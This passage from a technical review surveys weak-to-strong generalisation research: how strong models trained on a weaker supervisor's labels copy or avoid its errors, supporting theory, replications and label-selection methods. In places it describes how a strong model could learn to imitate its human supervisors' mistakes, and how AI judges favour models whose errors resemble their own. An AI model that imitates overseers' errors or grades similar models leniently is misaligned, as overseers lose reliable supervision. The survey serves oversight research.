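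Burns and colleagues also tried several standard ways of limiting how far training can change a model, a loss designed for noisy labels, and rephrased questions, but none reliably improved the results. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. The researchers did not tune these methods carefully, so the failures are only weak evidence against them.

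### Does the student learn the supervisor's mistakes?

With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor exactly, including the mistakes, and so perform no better. Burns and colleagues looked for signs that real students were starting to copy their supervisors' mistakes.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had been through the training data once. The student was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that also applied to new questions. This was not memorisation in the usual sense, because it had not yet seen any example twice. Stopping at the moment of highest true accuracy would have raised recovery by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels captured only about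 a third of that gain on the language tasks. A developer without correct labels could not find the best moment to stop, so Burns and colleagues use the 5- and 15-point gains to measure how much accuracy the student lost by learning these errors, and do not present stopping at that moment as a usable method.

Agreement between the two models gives a more direct measure. Suppose the supervisor is right on a share $w$ of the test questions, and the student agrees with it on a share $a$. They can both be right on at most a share $w$, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least $a - w$. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, the student has repeated at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. On all three kinds of task, naively trained students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, often by a noticeable margin.

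But the larger students agreed with the supervisor less, especially on the questions it got wrong, even though they had more capacity to fit its answers and were being trained to do so. One possible reason is that a smaller model's errors are hard for a pretrained model to fit with limited fine-tuning. The confidence loss further reduced how often students copied the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the cases where this loss worked best, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor's.

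A student may also have better information than its answers reflect. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations without changing the model. On a selection of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels scored 72% when applied to the original model and 78% when the model had first been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels scored 82%. Training on flawed answers had therefore made the correct ones easier to find in the model's activations, although training the probe still requires correct labels.

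### The pattern of errors matters more than their number

Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. In one experiment, each supervisor was a linear probe that could use only some of a model's internal features, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore imitate the supervisor exactly, and it became only slightly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then trained the student on correct labels that they had randomly flipped until the error rate exactly matched that supervisor's, and the student became much more accurate than the labels. When they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, the student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own errors, as the theory of noisy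 labels predicts.

Another comparison on the language tasks used sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong about different questions. Some were wrong at random, some on the longest questions and some where a strong model was least certain. Students' results varied widely. They quickly learned the error when the wrong labels were on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

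In the most extreme test, the researchers made imitation trivial. They added a sentence to every question saying whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, then asked what the student thought. The student could fit its training labels perfectly by repeating the supervisor's opinion. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%, with a margin of error of more than 4.6 points. So a pretrained student outperforms its supervisor only when the supervisor's answers are harder to predict than the right ones.

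People also tend to make more errors on harder problems. To isolate the effect of missing hard examples, Burns and colleagues trained models on only easy chess puzzles with correct answers, using difficulty cut-offs between ratings of 800 and 1300. Fine-tuning improved the models' average performance, and they often got better at puzzles somewhat harder than any in their training set. On puzzles rated above 2000, however, they did no better than before, or slightly worse.

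### Two reasons the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues identify two ways in which their setup may be easier than the problem it stands for. One, which they call imitation saliency, concerns how easily a model can imitate its supervisor's errors. A large language model has had little reason to learn how small language models go wrong, but it has read an enormous amount of text by people, including their characteristic mistakes. If people supervise such a model, it may already be able to predict what they will say, and then the easiest way to fit their labels is to answer as they would. The experiment with the added sentence suggests how badly that could go, although it is an extreme case because real supervisors do not write their verdict into the question, so a model would have to infer it.

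The finding that larger students copy fewer errors is therefore less reassuring, since it may hold only because the errors came from small models. Burns and colleagues suggested testing this directly by having schoolchildren label data for the strongest available models, but they did not run the test.

The other problem is pretraining leakage. People who could already do these tasks wrote much of the text in GPT-4's pretraining data, which almost certainly included science questions like those in the benchmark, along with their answers. Fine-tuning may therefore only have to bring out what the model already learned from that text. Prompting results give this some support. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues prompted the models with five solved examples instead of fine-tuning them. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. A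 model with superhuman abilities might have developed them in some other way, such as reinforcement learning, without seeing examples of superhuman work, and those abilities could be harder to bring out.

Burns and colleagues tested for leakage with images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and their students were models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The researchers kept the DINO models fixed, trained linear probes on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested the probes on 10,000 others.

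| Student model | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so a student can outperform its teacher without having seen the answers during pretraining. However, the experiment covers only two models and one task, and because people can also recognise the objects, it does not test knowledge that people lack. As in chess, the better student gained more accuracy but recovered a smaller share of its gap.

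Later work confirms that the student's pretraining is essential, at least for language models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of snapshots from the pretraining of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. Students outperformed their supervisors only when they started from later snapshots, and the transition was fairly sharp. Success also correlated with how far the model had come to represent concepts as simple directions in its activations.

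This fits the leakage explanation, but it fits equally well with the more favourable explanation that the model developed better general-purpose representations. As pretraining continues, a model is trained on more text that resembles the test questions, and its representations also improve. The DINO result suggests that good representations can be enough for some tasks, but neither study shows how much of GPT-4's success on the language tasks came from representations and how much from leakage.

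### What held up on other models

The central finding has replicated well on the kind of task where it was strongest. In 2024, Scherlis and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 language datasets. Four were uninformative because every model scored nearly perfectly. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21. Their standard setup included the confidence loss, so the result doesn't test naive training alone.

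Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran a larger replication with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original tasks, also using the confidence loss. Before training, the strong models averaged 75.1%, below the supervisors' 79.2%. After training on the weak labels, they reached 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%, for a PGR of about 46%, similar to the original results. The students began behind their supervisors, so a head start cannot explain their final lead.

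Evidence for the confidence loss is weaker on open models. EleutherAI found that it did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This does not contradict the original result, because by EleutherAI's estimate its models fall in the size range where Burns and colleagues also found little effect. The jump to nearly 80% still needs to be tested at a much larger scale.

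EleutherAI also tried training a fresh student on the first student's answers, using two other loss functions, and using probes to filter or replace suspicious labels. None of these consistently improved results. The group took this to suggest that simple training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, a student may still fall short of its ceiling because the ceiling model learned something new from its correct labels, rather than because the student left knowledge unused.

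Goel and colleagues suggest that the ceiling may be too low. The weakly supervised students correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge that only the supervisor had. Part of that figure could be chance, because two training runs of the same model will disagree on some close calls. Still, a student that correctly answered every question that either model got right would average 89.2%, about three points above the supposed ceiling. On the questions that the ceiling model got right and the supervisor got wrong, the students scored 71.9%, so they avoided most of the supervisor's mistakes there.

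They also found that students improved more when their errors overlapped less with their supervisor's. The correlation between error similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. This may explain some of the variation between tasks that Burns and colleagues left unexplained.

The size of the recovery varies widely outside yes-or-no questions. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports results on two sets of mathematics problems before applying its own method. With Llama 3 8B supervising the 70B version, the student recovered 7% of the gap on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 36% on MATH, which is harder. A pair of DeepSeek models recovered 51% and 66% respectively. The PGR from one pair of models is therefore a poor guide to the PGR from another. The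 result for reward modelling is difficult to check because the ChatGPT preference data are proprietary.

Students do not always beat their supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) examines what happens when the student's training images differ in kind from those the supervisor learned on. The tests used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial damage such as blur and noise. For 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, the naively trained student did worse than its supervisor. In the original experiments, each supervisor trained on correct labels for half of a dataset and then labelled the other half, so the student's data resembled the supervisor's. Supervising a superhuman model would be more like the ImageNet-C tests, because people would be judging work unlike anything they had learned to judge.

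## Why can the student surpass its teacher?

A theory of weak-to-strong generalisation has to explain what stops the student from copying its supervisor, and why this blocks the supervisor's wrong answers more than its right ones. Most of the proofs concern models far simpler than GPT-4, so their assumptions matter as much as their results.

### Errors the student cannot express

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) considers a student built on a pretrained model that turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation. The paper assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the representation and trains only a simple function on top of it, such as a weighted sum. The task is to predict a number, and the error is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions.

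Write $D(f,g)$ for that difference, $f^*$ for the truth, $f_w$ for the supervisor and $f_s$ for the trained student. Under two further assumptions, explained below,

$$D(f_s, f^*) \le D(f_w, f^*) - D(f_s, f_w).$$

The last term is the misfit, which is how much the student still disagrees with the supervisor after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20.

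Suppose a supervisor grades two essays that have the same representation in the student. Both deserve a 5, but the supervisor gives one a 4 and the other an 8, for a mean squared error of $(1+9)/2 = 5$. The student has to give both the same grade, and the closest fit to the supervisor's grades is 6. Its misfit, the mean squared difference from those grades, is $(4+4)/2 = 4$, and its error against the correct grade is 1. The student is more accurate because it cannot reproduce the supervisor's inconsistency, though it still grades too high by the supervisor's average of one point.

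The proof is geometric. It treats every possible function as a point, with $D$ as the squared distance between points. The functions the student can express form a region, and training picks the point in that region closest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that the region contains the truth and is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside. A small step from the student towards the truth therefore stays inside the region, so it can't bring the student closer to the supervisor. This means that the lines from the student to the truth and to the supervisor must meet at a right angle or a wider one. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to truth plus the squared distance from student to supervisor. For weighted sums the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the improvement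 equals the misfit, as in the essay example.

If the truth lies outside the region, misfit can be harmful. Suppose the two essays deserve a 4 and an 8. The supervisor's scores are now perfect, the student still gives both essays a 6, and the misfit of 4 is all new error. Charikar and colleagues produced this result deliberately by letting the better model teach the worse one, and the misfit then matched the *loss* in accuracy. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data, because an eight-layer network then learned a worse representation than a two-layer one. The larger model was therefore the weaker one, since strength in this theory depends on the quality of a model's representations, not its size.

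In experiments on artificial data, the improvement was almost exactly equal to the misfit. Plots for real tasks, including predicting the properties of molecules and grading essays written by learners of English, showed a similar trend, but the bound did not hold exactly. On one set of molecules, the bound (the supervisor's error minus the misfit) was 0.90 for the best student, but its actual error was 1.07. On another, the bound was −0.89, although a squared error cannot be negative. A looser version of the theorem allows for such cases. It adds a term for how far the student's best possible fit is from the truth, and other terms that shrink as the fourth root of the number of examples grows, so halving those other terms takes 16 times as much data.

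The theorem does not apply when training changes the whole network, because the region is then generally not convex. In tests with three non-convex kinds of function, improvement still tracked misfit, but these tests used only artificial data. The theorem also does not cover classification, which includes the yes-or-no tasks on which Burns and colleagues had most success. Their comparison of equally accurate labels showed that the type of error matters in classification, as well as the amount.

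The theorem also predicts no improvement for a student flexible enough to match every weak label. Large language models are often that flexible, so something else has to stop them from matching every label.

### Wrong labels with correct neighbours

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that fitting a wrong label can force the student to make mistakes elsewhere. Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

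Suppose a keyword rule wrongly labels a review positive because it calls a film "an incredible waste of time", but correctly labels a paraphrase that says "a horrible waste of time" as negative. A student that only counts words can fit both labels by learning the rule and nothing else. A pretrained student represents the two reviews as nearly the same, so it tends to give them the same answer. If the wrongly labelled review has three correctly labelled paraphrases, copying the wrong label removes one training error and adds three, so the student does better by contradicting the rule on that review.

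The supervisor does not label the paraphrase "a complete waste of time", but the student will probably classify it as negative because it resembles phrases labelled negative. A student can therefore learn to handle cases its supervisor did not label.

The theory requires robustness and expansion. Robustness means that the student usually gives a case and its neighbours the same label. The neighbours here are paraphrases, but other definitions work. Expansion means that, among cases with the same true label, any sufficiently large group that the teacher labelled correctly and the student gets right has enough neighbours that the teacher labelled wrongly. If the group makes up a share $u$ of the correctly labelled cases, its neighbours must include more than a share $cu$ of the wrongly labelled ones. With $c = 0.8$, if the student is right on half of the correctly labelled reviews, the neighbours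 of those reviews include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The student gets those right as well if it gives neighbours the same label.

Let $r$ be the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, and $d$ the rate at which the student disagrees with the weak labels. For a student that always treats neighbours alike and fits the weak labels reasonably well, the bound is

$$\text{student's error} \le d + r\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right).$$

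With $r = d = 0.10$ and $c = 0.8$, the new bound limits the student's error to 8%. Adding the student's disagreement with the supervisor to the supervisor's error would give a limit of 20%. The new bound guarantees that the student has a lower error than its supervisor when $c$ is greater than $2d/(3r)$. An earlier bound for labelling functions, which ignored the student's representation, was $4r(1-r)$, or 36% in this example.

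Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews, using a simple classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model. They generated paraphrases with language models and estimated $c$. The bounds in the table come from a sharper version of the formula, and the student's errors are the worst of five training runs.

| True label | Expansion $c$ | Rule's error | Bound | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
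| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the rule on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. On reviews with no label, its error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing. These results could have contradicted the theory, but they come from one small task. Finding the group with the worst expansion is also computationally intractable, so the measured values of $c$ are estimates that may be too high.

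Expansion also explains why some systematic errors survive. Suppose a grader gets every double negative wrong, and the neighbours of double negatives are mostly other double negatives. Few correct labels nearby contradict the mistake, so the student can copy it with little penalty.

### Errors the student learns last

A student that is able to copy all of its supervisor's errors may stop training before it does so. Medvedev and colleagues studied this possibility in 2025 with a simplified model, which *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) adopts and extends. The supervisor and student are both random-feature networks, in which the first layer is random and fixed, and training changes only the weights on its outputs. The supervisor has a limited number of neurons, and its output weights are the best possible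 for its random features. The student is infinitely wide and has no pretraining.

The student learns broad patterns faster than fine detail. After training for time $t$, it has learned a share

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

of each component of the supervisor's answers, where $\psi$ is large for broad patterns and small for fine detail. At $t = 5$ it has learned 99% of a component with $\psi = 1$ but only 5% of one with $\psi = 0.01$. If the truth is a broad pattern and the supervisor's errors are mostly in the detail, stopping at this point keeps nearly all of the truth and few of the errors. With unlimited training, the student ends up with exactly the supervisor's error.

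Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit. On a scale where a model that always answers zero has a squared error of 1, a student whose supervisor has an error of $L$ can reach an error of about $L^2$ at best, however well the developer chooses the stopping time. The student's error is therefore at best about 0.01 if the supervisor's is 0.10, and about 0.25 if the supervisor's is 0.50.

This has a consequence for the ceiling test. When the truth is a pattern that an infinitely wide student can learn fully, its ceiling has zero error. Measured in squared error, the best possible PGR is therefore about

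$$\frac{L - L^2}{L} = 1 - L,$$

or 90% with the better supervisor and 50% with the worse one. In this model, a student can greatly outperform an imperfect supervisor but never quite reaches its ceiling.

Oliveira and Paquette find that a good stopping time gets within a constant factor of $L^2$ when the truth has a single level of complexity. Their result for ReLU networks, a common type, assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, an assumption that simulations support. When the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, the improvement can be smaller because the patterns need different stopping times. Their formula for the stopping time requires the supervisor's error and the complexity of the truth, which a developer would not normally know.

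Random-feature networks cannot learn new features, but the student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) can. The paper uses artificial images made of patches. Some patches contain easy signals of the correct label, others contain hard signals, and the rest contain noise. In a picture of a dog, the face might be an easy signal and the tail a hard one. The supervisor is a linear network that can use easy signals but does no better than chance on images with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that could in principle classify every image correctly.

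The student can surpass its supervisor because some images contain both signals. The supervisor can label these images correctly from the easy signal, and the student can use the same labels to learn the hard one. The student can then recognise a dog from its tail alone, which its supervisor cannot do. The proof requires enough of these images.

Oh and colleagues find that the outcome depends on the amount of data. When data are scarce, the student fits even the wrong labels by memorising noise in individual images. Within this setting, memorisation does little harm to accuracy on new images if the dataset is large enough, but lowers it if the dataset is too small. When data are abundant, the student reaches nearly zero error on new images early in training, while its predictions still differ from many of the wrong labels. In experiments, training until the student fitted every label brought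 it back close to the supervisor's level. Early stopping is therefore most useful when weak labels are plentiful, although developers might also be tempted to train for longer in that case.

### What pretraining contributes

These two models improve on their supervisors without pretraining, but language models seem to need it. In a May 2026 paper, Yao and colleagues offer an explanation based on a task in which the student must find one correct direction in a high-dimensional space. They assume the concept is hard, with no linear or quadratic trend to guide the search.

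In a space with 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the correct one. A student that starts from a random direction and trains on a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions makes almost no progress, even when every label is correct. Without pretraining, the ceiling (the student trained on correct labels) therefore performs worse than the supervisor, which has a meaningful correlation with the truth.

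Pretraining can place the student in a region around the correct direction where training works. If $\delta$ is the student's distance from the truth, the pull towards the truth is at least

$$\mu\delta^2 - \varphi\delta,$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly correct labels would pull it and $\varphi$ limits the distortion from the supervisor's errors. This is positive as long as $\delta$ is greater than $\varphi/\mu$. The student is certain to make progress only until it reaches that distance, and more labels with the same bias need not take it any further. It outperforms the supervisor if it ends up with a smaller error than the supervisor's.

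This account predicts a threshold during pretraining, which fits the sharp transition that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia and OLMo. But for three example networks, the region the theorem guarantees extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the correct direction, compared with up to about 50 degrees in their simulations. Yao and colleagues accept that other kinds of model can improve on their supervisors without pretraining, and limit their claim to language models.

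*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, May 2026) gives a more detailed account of elicitation. It models the true reward as a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction. For each task, pretraining gives the student a small subspace that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. The supervisor specialises in one task. The student generates its own inputs, mostly within that task's subspace, and trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's scores.

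The number of examples the student needs grows as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace. Without prior knowledge, any method needs a number at least proportional to the full dimension $d$. If $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$, the student needs roughly 1,000 examples, while a method without prior knowledge needs roughly 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. This result gives a precise form to the claim that a weak supervisor only has to identify something the student nearly knows.

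Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student keeps what it has learned about other tasks if those tasks have more neurons than the target task. Ordinary fine-tuning, which in their comparison uses inputs from the whole space and the true score for the task, can erase this learning when the tasks are similar. A student cannot pass the transfer test if training on one task damages its performance on others.

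However, the theorem guarantees alignment with the correct direction only down to the supervisor's own alignment error, which it assumes is already small. It does not show that the student beats its supervisor at the supervisor's own speciality. The student's advantage is that it learns the task efficiently and keeps its other abilities. The paper's title therefore overstates how well the result explains why a student becomes more accurate than its labels.

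### Different knowledge in the two models

The supervisor makes errors that the student must avoid, but according to Goel and colleagues, it also had knowledge that the student lacked. Two models with the same accuracy may get different questions right.

To test this, they needed a measure of whether two models make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of them. A standard correction compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement expected by chance $c_{\text{exp}}$:

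$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If those two models agree on 91% of questions, then $\kappa = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to use the probabilities models assign to each answer, and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

In the replication described above, the supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Goel and colleagues measured similarity before weak-to-strong training, so it could be used to predict improvement, whereas misfit can only be measured afterwards. The link they found between dissimilar errors and larger improvements is only a correlation. To show that dissimilarity causes improvement, researchers would need to make one model less like another without making it less capable.

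Given this finding, students would have less to gain from their supervisors if models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Goel and colleagues examined 130 language models on two difficult sets of questions, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the correction for chance. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it. It is uncertain whether the trend also holds between supervisors and students, because the comparison grouped models of similar accuracy, while weak-to-strong pairs are deliberately unequal.

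Similarity between models also affects grading. When Goel and colleagues used nine language models to judge other models' answers, every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

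### Can these theories explain the poor results on reward modelling?

None of them directly explains why students recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting human preferences. Disagreement between annotators is a plausible cause, but random disagreement in the test labels is not enough to explain the result, because it would shrink the gaps between supervisor, student and ceiling by the same factor and leave the PGR unchanged.

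Systematic preferences are a better candidate explanation. A ceiling model can learn the habits of OpenAI's annotators directly from their choices. The student sees evidence of them only through a smaller model's answers, and its pretraining may not have taught it to recognise them. If so, the supervisor had less to elicit, and the theories based on pretraining would predict a low PGR. Researchers could test this by comparing recovery on preference questions that have an objectively better answer with recovery on questions of taste.

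Under the neighbourhood theory, a student that treats similar cases alike will spread errors as well as correct them if small changes often reverse the correct verdict. For example, two answers to a coding question may be almost identical except for one mistake that makes the second useless. Both models may also favour long, fluent answers, in which case the supervisor's errors would reinforce the student's own. These ideas remain conjectures because Charikar and colleagues, Lang and colleagues and Goel and colleagues all ran their tests on other kinds of task.

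Developers can check parts of these theories without ground truth, but not the parts that would show whether the student has improved. They can measure misfit by comparing the student's answers with the supervisor's, but the same amount of misfit could accompany an improvement or a loss, depending on whether the student can represent the truth. They can also test whether the student treats paraphrases alike, but measuring expansion requires knowing which labels are wrong. The theories of early stopping and pretraining depend on properties of the truth.

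The similarity measure comes closest to being usable. Measuring observed agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If each model gives a single answer per question, the correction for chance requires only each model's overall accuracy, which a modest sample is enough to estimate. With 400 reliably checked answers, the standard error for a model that is 80% accurate is two percentage points.

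## Can the remaining gap be closed?

Naive weak-to-strong training uses every weak label and nothing else. Most methods developed since 2023 add information from correct labels on a related task, from the strong model's own judgments (as the confidence loss does), or from extra help for the supervisor. The number of correct labels each method needs matters because a developer who has them can also train on them directly, as Zhu and colleagues showed for older forms of weak supervision.

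### Choosing which labels to trust

The most direct approach is to discard the weak labels that are probably wrong. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide on difficult tasks, where it can be confident and wrong, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues use its internal activations instead. Their method has four steps:

1. The weak model answers questions from a dataset with known answers, and the researchers mark each of its answers right or wrong.
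2. They train a small neural network, which they call a trust function, to predict those marks from the weak model's activations at the end of its answer.
3. The weak model labels new questions. The trust function scores each label, and the researchers keep the labels with the highest scores.
4. They train the strong model on the labels they kept.

For multiple-choice questions, they trained the trust function on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and applied it to five other question sets. Qwen3-0.6B averages 52.6% on those sets, but about 98% of the labels the trust function kept were correct. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. "Random" means weak labels chosen at random, except in mathematics, where the sample also balanced easy and hard problems.

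| Task | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
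| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

In the first row, random weak labels improved the student by only 0.9 points, while trusted labels improved it by 7.1 and correct labels by 7.4. PGR rises only from 83% with random labels to 99% with trusted ones, because it includes the student's lead over its weak supervisor before training. Across all eight pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions, trusted labels did as well as correct ones in five cases, better in one and worse in two. The method helped OLMo2 much less in chess, where the 13B student was still 13 points short of its ceiling.

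The last row shows that a student can score above the ceiling. The ceiling here is the score of a student trained on the same number of correctly labelled puzzles, and some puzzles are more useful for training than others. When the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's correct ones, the student scored 43.6%, so most of its lead over the ceiling came from the choice of puzzles. The trust function tended to select easier puzzles, but that can't fully explain the lead, because the 14B student scored 35.9% when trained on a random sample of the same difficulty, slightly worse than with an ordinary random sample.

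The main reservation is that the trust functions learned from correctly labelled data. In chess, these data were puzzles of the same kind as the student's, so the natural comparison is with a student trained directly on those puzzles. In the other tasks, the correct labels came from different datasets but in the same format. Trust functions became less accurate when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

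A developer must also decide how many labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest checking a small sample from the target task. If a share $\hat r$ of the $n$ checked labels above some trust score is wrong, the true error rate above that score is at most

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 500 checked labels and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is about 0.055, so a developer who wants at most 10% errors has to see no more than 4.5% in the sample. In their test, this rule kept 16.1% of the labels and met the 10% target. Strictly, the guarantee holds for a cut-off fixed in advance, not for the best of several.

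### When the student already knows the answer

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study when a student needs a weak label. They had the strong student, Qwen-14B, answer science questions from the ARC dataset, and used the correct answers to train it to predict whether it would get a question right. On a new task, the student trains on its own answer if it predicts at least an 80% chance of being right. Otherwise it trains on a blend weighted 90% to the weak label and 10% to the labels of similar questions.

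With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, this raised PGR from 45% to 71% on SciQ (another set of science questions), from 18% to 41% on BoolQ (a reading test), and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA (a test of commonsense reading). The confidence loss reached 59%, 33% and 21% respectively. These differences are smaller when measured in accuracy. On SciQ the gain was 2.5 points, because only 9.6 points separated the supervisor from the ceiling.

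Much of the gain may also come from the ARC labels themselves. The researchers trained one student to predict its own correctness on ARC but did not use the predictions to choose labels. That student got 64% on SciQ (about three quarters of the full improvement), 33% on BoolQ (about two thirds) and 30% on CosmosQA (about a third).

The student's ability to tell which questions it can answer also transferred unevenly. This can be measured by the chance that a question it can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, where 50% is guessing. After training on ARC, that chance was 89% on SciQ but 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Even training on GSM8K raised it only to 69%. The method is therefore least reliable on the hard, unfamiliar tasks where a weak supervisor most needs help.

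A method can use correct answers in less obvious ways. Chan and colleagues built a filter for biological reasoning that needs no expert labels for individual steps, but its automated judges are given the correct final answer. The filter also generates many continuations from a step and counts how often they reach that answer.

### Choosing examples that teach more

Keeping only the labels most likely to be right can discard the examples a student would learn most from. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, argue that the most useful examples contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can learn. In the theory of Oh and colleagues, the dog pictures that show both face and tail are such examples. A dataset's overlap density is the share of its examples that contain both patterns.

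Shin and colleagues look for overlapping examples without using correct labels. They separate out the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern, and compare their representations with those of the remaining examples. A confidently labelled example that closely resembles a low-confidence one probably contains both patterns.

The experiments used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, with linear probes on 19 datasets. Students generally improved as the share of overlapping examples rose, but they did worse than their supervisors on some datasets where such examples were too few or too hard to detect.

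The idea can also guide the collection of new data. A developer with several sources of unlabelled examples can repeatedly sample from the source with the highest value of

$$\hat o + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}},$$

where $\hat o$ is the source's estimated overlap density, $n$ is how often the developer has sampled it and $T$ is the total number of rounds. The second term favours sources that the developer has seldom tried. With one source at 90% overlap and another at 10%, this produced better students than random sampling on some datasets, including a set of Amazon reviews. It was an easy choice, however, because Shin and colleagues had built the two sources to differ.

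### Using the student's own consistency

A model's verdict on which of two replies is better should not depend on the order in which they appear. Contrast-consistent search uses checks like this to find a direction in the model's activations that may represent the truth. It trains a linear probe, without labels, to give confident verdicts that switch between "first" and "second" when the replies are swapped.

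Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a method that combines this probe with weak labels. A consistent probe could equally well mark every worse reply as the better one, so the method first picks the interpretation that agrees with most of the weak labels. It trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the weak label agree. Then it makes small random changes to the student and moves it in the directions that raise

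$$\big(1 - |p_{AB} - (1-p_{BA})|\big) \times |2p_{AB} - 1|.$$

Here $p_{AB}$ is the student's probability that reply A is better when A comes first, and $p_{BA}$ is its probability that B is better when B comes first. A student that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8. A student that favours whichever reply comes first, giving 0.9 both times, scores 0.16. A student that always answers 0.5 is consistent but scores zero.

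The final predictions combine 16 students trained in this way, and the method recovered 93% of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. However, a student can be confident and consistent without being correct. One that always prefers the longer reply would score almost 1. Training on the weak labels can steer the student away from such a rule only if the labels do not fit the same rule.

Unsupervised elicitation removes the weak supervisor and trains the strong model on its own judgments. Wen and colleagues tuned a version based on the model's answers before training, along with three other existing methods, and none of the four recovered more than 23% of the gap on the same dataset. A model's own judgments are useful as labels only where they are already fairly good, or where its mistakes are scattered enough for training to average them out.

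### Helping the supervisor

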